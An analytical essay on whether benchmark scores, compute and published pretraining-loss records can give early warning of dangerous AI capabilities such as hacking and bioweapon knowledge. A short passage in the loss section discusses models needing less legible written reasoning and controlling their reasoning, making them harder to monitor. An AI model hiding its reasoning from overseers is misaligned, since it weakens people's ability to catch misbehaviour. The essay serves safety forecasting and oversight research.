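Predictions were most reliable when they used three components rather than a single general score. The resulting formulas can look odd when written in terms of the original benchmarks. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight (34) is on a multilingual test of working out what pronouns refer to, and the next largest (20) is on programming. General knowledge gets a weight of 2. Programming might share something with arithmetic, but the pronoun test's weight looks more like a coincidence in a sample of a few dozen models.

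The two equations also define a joint jump precisely. Suppose a developer discovers a better training method. Its $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ change, so forecasts from compute are too low on every task. If the assumption about families is right, the second equation still holds, and anyone who runs the eight benchmarks on the new model can correct the forecasts for all the other tasks. That would help a developer decide which dangerous abilities to test first. But the general scores would still be a coincident indicator, since they would rise at the same time as the dangerous abilities rather than before them.

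### Forecasts for later models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared general scores with compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores. They took 38 models with scores on six ordinary benchmarks and split them into four groups by release date. They fitted curves to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. When they used the general factor to predict a benchmark, they calculated the factor without that benchmark. They also tried Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

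| What the forecaster knows about the new model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General factor from the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Predictions based on the general factor had less than half the error of those based on release date, and about two thirds the error of those based on compute. Suppose a developer worries about any model scoring above 50% on some test, and its new model is predicted to score 40%. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true score exceeds 50% is about 7% when predicting from the general factor and 25% when predicting from release date. A 7% chance might justify postponing an expensive test, but a 25% chance probably would not.

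None of the six benchmarks measured a dangerous ability. Pimpale and colleagues also used each predictor on its own, and did not test how much the general factor adds to a forecast that already uses both date and compute.

They then tried to forecast the best score at a given time, knowing only the new model's date or compute. Predicting the score directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting the general factor from the date, and then the score from the general factor, reduced the error to 8.2 points. This is probably because the general factor rises in nearly a straight line over time, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark. The improvement doesn't show that joint jumps help forecast a particular score, since a forecaster who knows only the date can't have noticed one. The figures are also noisy, because there are few leading models and some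 of the test periods lasted only two months.

Finally, Pimpale and colleagues forecast future scores by predicting Elo ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. For January 2026, they expected the best models to solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 87% with a carefully optimised one. This gap comes from the tools and instructions around the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, their simple setup solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public one solved 62%. Forecasting what a model can do therefore also requires predicting how much effort people will put into using it, which is especially hard to know about attackers.

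The hacking forecast was too slow. With optimised setups, the forecast score on Cybench was 66% in January 2026, rising to 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval for the later date of April 2026 to April 2029. Interpolating along the S-shaped curve gives roughly 75% for April 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle it was tested on. The best guess was at least eight months late, and the real date fell at the early edge of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predate large-scale training for reasoning.

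In principle, a forecaster who watched general scores could have done better. The forecast assumed that Elo ratings would keep rising in a straight line. If the actual ratings had come in above that line, using them in place of the expected ratings would have moved the predicted Cybench date earlier. Correcting an existing forecast in this way is a modest but sensible use for joint gains. Pimpale's backtests can't show how large the correction would have been or how early it would have come.

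One forecast for automated AI research estimated that models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, around December 2026. Its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that the estimated date alone was almost useless.

### Tasks that break the pattern

A few successful predictions might only mean that the researchers happened to choose predictable tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines all 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Researchers in such studies try to predict scores from pretraining loss, hoping that the scores will follow a simple curve that becomes a straight line when they rescale the loss. Scores followed such a curve on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly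 rose.

The choice of text for measuring loss also affected which models seemed to reach a given score sooner. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to get there sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

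Of the ten tasks that appeared in both the original study and a later one, three showed noticeably different patterns in the two studies. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study and rose steadily in the other, but the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

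The 39% figure counts only tasks that fit one particular curve, so an ability that takes off along an S-shape counts as a failure, even though Ruan's method could in principle fit it. Lourie's group also says the result reflects current practice, which better methods might improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that extends Du's: loss tracks capability across different model designs as well as sizes, provided that the training data stay the same. That condition limits the finding considerably, because developers routinely change the data between generations.

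Other benchmark scores seem to predict a particular ability better than loss does, but they fail on some tasks too. On one of Ruan and colleagues' additional tasks, transliterating words into phonetic symbols, the predicted curve only roughly matched the real one. They suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skill involved. If so, dangerous abilities that depend on an unusual skill would be hard to predict for the same reason.

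Kearns tested this more systematically on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to recommending films. The test hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. It then related those abilities to the bottom 80% of scores on the hidden task and used that relationship to predict the top 20%. This resembles the real forecasting problem, which is to predict how stronger models will perform from the results of weaker ones.

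Kearns predicted the hidden scores with a structured model that combines factor analysis with model size, with Ruan's method, and with size alone. The average squared errors were 1.16, 1.47 and 3.56, respectively, on a logistic scale where an error of 1 is enough to mistake a score of 50% for one of 73%. The difference between the structured model and Ruan's method could easily be chance ($p = 0.64$), but both beat size alone on all 19 tasks.

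Prediction error varies greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Ruan's method had a squared error of 0.09 on questions about a table of penguins and 10.09 on working out when someone could have done something. The penguin task closely resembles another task in the collection, and the same models tend to do well on both. A developer who wants to predict a dangerous ability doesn't know in advance whether the error will be small or large.

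### Reading the residuals

A wrong prediction can also be useful, because the size and pattern of its residuals are informative. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, is a good example from Ruan's data. It used almost the same compute as Pythia-12B, which was trained with a more ordinary recipe, so Pythia's scores can serve as a rough prediction of the scores to expect from that much compute. The table uses percentages, with residuals calculated before rounding.

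| Benchmark | Predicted (Pythia-12B) | Actual (Phi-2) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 26 | 58 | +32 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 41 | 61 | +20 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12 | 49 | +38 |

All four of Phi-2's residuals are positive, which suggests that something about its training recipe produced a general gain that the compute figures don't explain. Part of that gain may still come from compute, since the figures leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

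The pattern is very different for CodeLlama 7B, which Meta made by training Llama-2 7B further, mainly on computer code. With Llama-2 7B's scores as the prediction, the residuals are −13, −13 and −17 on the first three benchmarks and +21 on programming. A single positive residual like this suggests a narrow gain. Here we know the gain came from training in a real skill, but a model trained on the answers to the programming test could produce the same pattern. One would have to test the model on new programming problems to tell the two apart.

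Even the Phi-2 example is less clear than it looks in the table. Phi-2 scored 53% on the multilingual pronoun test and Pythia scored 68%, so the gains would not have been uniform if this test had been included as a fifth benchmark. The sizes of the residuals are also hard to compare, because Pythia's 26% on MMLU is close to guessing, while its 70% on HellaSwag leaves much less room for improvement. A careful analyst would put the scores on a logistic scale and compare Phi-2 with many models instead of one.

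For a joint jump to say anything about an untested ability, residuals on different tasks have to go together. Kearns's data suggest that they do. Before any adjustment, scores on the 19 tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part that model size predicts, the average was still 0.48. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.48, a model's average residual on four tasks would correlate with its residual on a fifth at

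$$\frac{4 \times 0.48}{\sqrt{4(1 + 3 \times 0.48)}} \approx 0.61$$

and would explain about 38% of the variation in it. This is a useful amount of information, though far from enough to replace a direct test. It is also probably an overestimate of what a joint jump adds. Size takes no account of the amount or quality of training data, or of the release date, so newer models will tend to do better for their size on everything.

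A direct test of the forecasting claim would go through one developer's releases in order and fit an equation such as

$$D_{n+1} = a + b J_n + c\,t_{n+1} + d \log C_{n+1} + g T_n + \text{error}$$

Here $D_{n+1}$ is the next model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, and $J_n$ is the current model's average residual on several unrelated benchmarks. The other terms are the next model's release date and compute, and the current model's score on the same test. If the forecasting claim is right, $b$ is positive and including $J_n$ improves predictions for releases left out of the fit. Replacing $D_{n+1}$ with $D_n$, and using the current model's release date and compute, would test the weaker claim that a jump reveals a danger in the same model.

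No published study seems to have run either version. Kearns comes closest to the weaker one but used ordinary reasoning tasks, while Pimpale forecast results on a hacking test but left it out of the backtests. One obvious obstacle is a shortage of models. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 releases, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85, even before allowing for the other terms. Few developers have released that many models, so the test would need to pool several companies, which would reintroduce the differences in efficiency that Ruan's method was designed to handle.

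### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Some simpler studies have tested only whether dangerous abilities correlate with general scores. One of them, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), mainly examined whether supposed safety benchmarks measure safety or just general capability. Its tests included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computers.

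Ren's group calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with WMDP results. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The group reports these as negative numbers because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.) For comparison, the group cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams. Hazardous knowledge in these models was evidently closely tied to general knowledge.

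But compute did equally well as a predictor, with correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86. Did the general score add anything for someone who already knew the compute? Ren and colleagues don't report this, but one can estimate it with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities go together when a third is held fixed:

$$r_{DG \cdot C} = \frac{r_{DG} - r_{DC}\,r_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DC}^2)(1 - r_{GC}^2)}}$$

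$D$ is the hazardous-knowledge score, $G$ is the general score, and $C$ is the compute. The NeurIPS version of the paper by Ren and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.94 between general score and compute.

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with compute | General score, with compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
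| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The last column is rough because the figures behind it come from slightly different sets of models. With compute estimates for only 21 models, a partial correlation would have to be above about 0.44 to stand out from chance. None of these is, so general scores could add a moderate amount of information or none. It would be surprising if they added none, since Kearns and Pimpale found that they were clearly better predictors than size and compute on ordinary tasks. Knowledge tests may be a special case, since scores on them plausibly depend on how much text a model was trained on.

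Pimpale and colleagues note that developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. Outsiders can use a general score in its place, even if the score adds nothing for the developer, who already knows the compute.

Newer measurements broadly agree. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge had risen within all four commercial model families they tested. This knowledge was only weakly to moderately related to how well a model resists misuse and to how harmful its answers are when it complies. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which follows Meta's safety framework, compares a new coding model with three open models of similar capability, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. The new model did no better than the others across the report's biology and chemistry tests. A strong link between general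 and hazardous knowledge would predict this result, but one model is too few to estimate how often that prediction fails.

### From knowing to doing

WMDP questions resemble an exam, and most of the general benchmarks in Ren's study were exams too. General scores seem less closely linked to the ability to carry out a harmful task. The NeurIPS version of the study includes a test of exploiting software flaws from the CyberSecEval 2 suite. Scores on this test correlated with general capability at 0.31 for base models, which have had only pretraining, and 0.49 for chat models. For the same models, cybersecurity knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.86 and 0.87.

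So general scores predict knowledge better than they predict the ability to exploit flaws, at least in 2024 models. However, the sample had only 22 chat models, and the true correlation for exploits could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. The correlation may also have been low because most models failed nearly every task, which would make the differences between their scores mostly luck, as on a saturated test. If so, the correlation should have risen as models became competent at hacking. But exploiting a flaw may instead depend on something general benchmarks don't measure, such as persistence over many steps, in which case the correlation should have stayed low.

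Some evidence favours the first explanation. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agentic tasks quite accurately from weaker models' results on ordinary benchmarks, and programming had a large weight in both formulas. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that CyberGym also loads on the general factor in the same direction as the other benchmarks. But an overall score averages out the peculiarities of individual tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen could use compute to predict average performance on a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. When Ruan's group held out the strongest fifth of models on one of the two collections, its predictions for those models were also somewhat too low. An attacker needs to succeed at a particular task, and underestimating the strongest models is more dangerous than overestimating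 them.

Almost no one has tested how well general scores predict ability in biology. The laboratory trial described by CSIS needed 153 participants to test whether a few AI models helped people with practical work. Measuring a correlation would require results for dozens of models, and no one is likely to run dozens of such trials.

Many tests of dangerous behaviour also mix what a model can do with what it is willing to do. In the NeurIPS study, more capable chat models were more likely to refuse to help with cyberattacks (correlation 0.55). *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found almost no relationship with general capability, with a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on hazardous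 biology. If a test counts a refusal as a failure, a very capable model can appear harmless until someone finds a way past its refusals. Repeating Ren's comparison on the models of 2026 would therefore require versions that don't refuse, and exploit tests hard enough that the best models still fail some.

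## Training-loss records published by the laboratories

Pretraining loss could give an earlier warning than benchmark scores, because a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If one underlying improvement in prediction raises scores on many unrelated benchmarks at once, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, loss should fall before the scores rise. An unusually steep fall would then be an early sign of a joint jump in scores, visible while the model was still in training.

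Laboratories rarely publish their loss figures, so outsiders could not check this on the leading models. Then, on 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record going back to GPT-3.5, and twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply.

### OpenAI's record

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, unforeseen abilities come mainly from better prediction, so loss is the main measure to track.

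OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, which is the loss itself, on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own code. Pachocki links particular levels to particular abilities. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists them:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
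| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Most tokens in a computer program are easy to guess, so the fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1 probably comes mainly from better predictions of the few that depend on understanding what the program does. That would explain how a seemingly tiny fall accompanied so much progress.

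A small fall may also mean more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where it is. Only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink. Here is how much of that part each step removes under two invented floors, using the 0.761 that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Step | Fall in loss | Share removed if the floor is 0.3 | Share removed if the floor is 0.6 |
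|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.15 | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.70 | 0.06 | 13% | 38% |

Reaching 0.70 would be a step about as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if we assume the lower floor, and nearly twice as big if we assume the higher one. Equal distances on the loss scale therefore need not represent equal amounts of progress, which is the same problem Lewis found in capability indices.

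### Predicted or matched afterwards

When Pachocki's post appeared, OpenAI had already trained the models behind the first four pairings and knew what they could do. Pachocki was matching known abilities to known losses, and only the last row of the list is a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, made this point in a comment, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would fall where on the axis. Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

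Pairings like these are easy to make in hindsight. A parent could note on a height chart that a child began walking at 75 centimetres, reading at 115 and doing algebra at 150. Taller children do generally know more algebra, but nobody could tell from the chart what the child will learn at 165 centimetres.

Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses perform alike, so loss is more likely than height to be part of the cause. But both their thresholds and OpenAI's became visible only after a model had crossed them.

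The only real forecast is Pachocki's expectation of further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, including some that nobody has a test for yet. It is hard to get wrong because it doesn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm it. A more useful forecast would specify a simulated network that current models fail to break into and the loss at which a successor will succeed.

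The match between loss and hacking ability is also less exact than it looks. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5's loss was similar to GPT-4.5's, which was 0.876. Yet GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Mythos Preview on several early hacking tests. An OpenAI model could therefore do a good deal of hacking well before loss fell to 0.8. Whether this contradicts Pachocki's threshold depends on what counts as "transformative".

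### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to it, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives METR's range for this speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

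The slow rate before the break is an average of a fast fall and a much slower one. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023. That took little more than a year at most, so the rate was at least 0.06 a year. Loss then fell by only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI's loss had therefore fallen quickly before, though perhaps not as quickly as in 2026.

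One explanation for the break is a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a very large training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary research and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

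The explanation matters for forecasting, because a backlog runs out. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The time it would take OpenAI to reach 0.70 depends on which past rate one extends:

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | 7 months |
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months |

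So even if 0.70 were a real threshold for some dangerous ability, these rates would put its arrival anywhere between February 2027 and spring 2028.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. This probably adds little random noise to the comparison, because every model predicts the same text. The greater risk is that the text is unrepresentative.

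A change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the record. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokeniser and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokeniser cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a new model's average loss will be 910/950, or 0.96, even though it predicts the file equally well. This error could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the early rate look too slow, but it could produce a steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

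The choice of text could have a larger effect. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Adding more code could lower loss on OpenAI's test set without improving predictions about history or chemistry. If the set also contains code written by OpenAI's recent models, later models may predict it well simply because it resembles their own output. OpenAI could test for both problems by publishing losses on several unrelated kinds of text, since a general improvement should lower all of them.

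Anthropic's record is a partial check on OpenAI's, since a flaw in OpenAI's test set would not affect it. Each company measures loss on its own code, so their levels aren't comparable, though Kaplan considers the slopes comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 0.031 a year using 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2, or about 0.022 using November, when Anthropic announced the model. With either date, Anthropic's rate of decline rose by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 7 for OpenAI's. Replacing Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's best internal model, at 0.225, raises the recent rate to about 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the speedup, because the earlier models appear in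 the record only once they were released.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it alone. The evidence that it misses gains from reinforcement learning comes from comparing it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the AECI. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
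| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anyone who used loss to decide which of these two models needed closer testing would have chosen the weaker one.

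The first three models have practically identical losses, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Most of the difference in their scores must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, including teaching o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. Loss can't measure that skill, because the model is tested on predicting the next token of someone else's text and has no room to write out intermediate steps. Pachocki accepts that written reasoning leaves perplexity unchanged even when it greatly improves the answers.

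Kaplan chose these cases as counterexamples, so they don't show how often loss is misleading. An index made up mostly of reasoning tests would also make the gain look broader than it was. But the cases show that reinforcement learning can raise a composite index substantially with almost no change in loss.

Breaks in the trend of OpenAI's loss have so far not matched breaks in the trend of its index scores either. The index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, as nostalgebraist observed, in the middle of the plateau in OpenAI's loss. In 2026, the loss began falling several times faster, but METR found no acceleration of that size in the ECI.

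Loss does much better among Anthropic's 2026 models, whose figures 机器之心 also reports:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
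| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and AECI correlate at −0.95 across these seven models, so models with lower loss almost always score higher. Date doesn't fully explain this, because the partial correlation controlling for month is still −0.89, whichever of the two dates is used for Fable 5.2. With seven models, a value beyond about −0.81 would be unlikely to arise by chance. This is some of the best available evidence that loss adds information beyond the date, although the models come from one company and some may share a pretraining run.

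Changes in loss don't explain every change in the index. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the index rose by almost the same amount.

A plausible reading of both tables is that loss predicts general scores well while a company's later training stays roughly the same, but poorly when it changes. Unfortunately, a new training method is one of the most likely causes of a joint jump in scores.

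Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because better algorithms have driven most recent progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the 2026 fall in loss came from bigger training runs. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's loss record adds to what they could learn from compute alone.

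### Whether later training only draws out what was there

Pachocki responds to cases like o3 by arguing that reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and clever prompts bring out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows. On this view, much of what o3 could do was latent in a base model with a loss of about 0.90, and OpenAI had reached roughly that level with GPT-4, eighteen months before it released o1. Loss would then have indicated these abilities well in advance, but nobody knew how to interpret it.

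One can write this as a ceiling. Let $A$ be a model's ability, $L$ its pretraining loss and $R$ its later training. Pachocki's view then implies something like

$$A(L, R) \le A_{\max}(L)$$

where $A_{\max}$ rises as loss falls. Kaplan's figures are compatible with this. o3 shows that the ceiling at a loss of 0.90 is at least 149 on the AECI, and GPT-4o was simply a long way below it.

But a ceiling this high gives little warning of new abilities. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If models with nearly the same loss can differ by three years of new abilities, a developer can't tell from the loss which of those abilities the next model will have. The idea of a ceiling also risks explaining too much,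 because one can describe any new ability as latent once it has appeared.

Experiments could help distinguish between the two views. A developer could apply the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses. If this training mainly draws out abilities the base models already have, the models with lower loss should gain much more. Another test would give a base model thousands of attempts at a hacking task before reinforcement learning. A few successes would suggest that the skill was already present and that training would make it reliable. Those successes would also be a more specific warning than the loss, but only if someone had thought to test for hacking.

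Loss is more directly linked to one ability that matters to safety, which is doing tasks without writing out the reasoning. 机器之心 reports, from Kaplan's post, that OpenAI found models could do more tasks this way as their loss fell. This makes sense, because loss measures what a model can predict without written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so a model that needs it less may be harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. These observations cover only a few models, but they give developers a reason to test for hidden reasoning before reinforcement learning begins if loss has fallen sharply.

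## The record of past jumps

Pachocki matched levels of loss to abilities when OpenAI already knew what its models could do. Someone reviewing past jumps in benchmark scores can easily make the same mistake by picking a famous jump, finding a danger that came after it and ignoring everything else. They can avoid this by setting the rules first, then applying them to unremarkable cases as well as famous ones.

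### Rules for reading the cases

A model counts as a joint jump if its general capability is at least three months ahead of the trend set by the best earlier models from any company. A jump above the developer's own trend is also worth noting, but it may only mean that the developer has caught up with its rivals.

An ability counts as new and dangerous here if a system is the first to succeed at a dangerous task that earlier systems failed, or if a developer adopts stronger safeguards because of it. The ability counts as following a jump if it appears in the same model, or within a year in a later model built with the same method. The lead time is the time between the first model with the jump and the first model with the ability. If they are the same model, the lead time is zero, even if nobody discovers the ability until much later.

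These cutoffs are arbitrary, and anyone choosing them in 2026 already knows roughly how the cases turned out. For example, lowering the first cutoff from three months to one month would reclassify Claude Mythos Preview from a doubtful jump to a probable one.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was better than its predecessor at translation, question answering, arithmetic and many other tasks. This was a joint jump by any ordinary standard, although no composite index existed and there were too few earlier models to define a trend. Over the next year, nobody found GPT-3 capable of harm on the scale of a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, though researchers at Georgetown University found that it could help people write disinformation. GPT-3 was therefore a false alarm, unless the definition of danger is widened to include disinformation.

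GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%, and that it improved on exams in many other subjects. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of 15 known software flaws when given their published descriptions. GPT-3.5 and several open models exploited none. The higher exam scores and the ability to exploit flaws arrived in the same model, so the scores gave no advance warning. The 13 months between the two reports were the time it took someone to run the test and publish the result.

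The reasoning models of September 2024 are the strongest case that joint benchmark gains give early warning of new dangerous capabilities. o1-mini's 5.2-point jump on Epoch AI's index equaled more than ten months of progress at the old rate, and even the low end of its uncertainty interval was about three months ahead of the old trend. OpenAI rated o1-mini's sister model, o1-preview, a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, up from "low" for GPT-4o, so some of the danger rose at the same time as the scores.

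The more serious developments came seven to ten months after the first reasoning models, and the models involved also reasoned at length before answering. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and in July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent.

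This is hard to count as a successful warning because the danger is uncertain, although the developers were really worried. Both companies described their safeguards as precautions. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the laboratory trial that CSIS describes, models from the same period made no significant difference to whether people completed the work.

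Direct tests also gave a warning. In February 2025, five months before it adopted the safeguards, OpenAI reported that its biology tests showed its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. This warning was far more specific than a general index could have provided. The jump in scores came earlier, but it gave no reason to prepare for biology in particular.

Whether GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts as a jump depends on which earlier models it is compared with. It scored 137 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 127 for GPT-4o nine months earlier. That gain is about twice what the old rate of 6 points a year would have produced, so GPT-4.5 was a jump relative to OpenAI's trend for models without long reasoning. That jump was a false alarm, because OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same risk ratings as o1 and no new danger appeared. But o1 had already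 scored 142.5, so GPT-4.5 was not a jump relative to the best earlier model, and that comparison would correctly have given no warning. GPT-4.5's loss was also misleading, because it was lower than o1's even though GPT-4.5 was less capable on the index.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Up to Opus 4.6, the company's leading models had followed a nearly straight line on its index, the AECI, rising by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. The slope after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the breakpoint was placed.

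The five-month estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. The company described the error bars as quite large. For Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model from June, the 95% interval extended about 4 points in each direction. If the interval for Mythos Preview was equally wide, that model could have been anywhere from seven weeks to almost nine months ahead.

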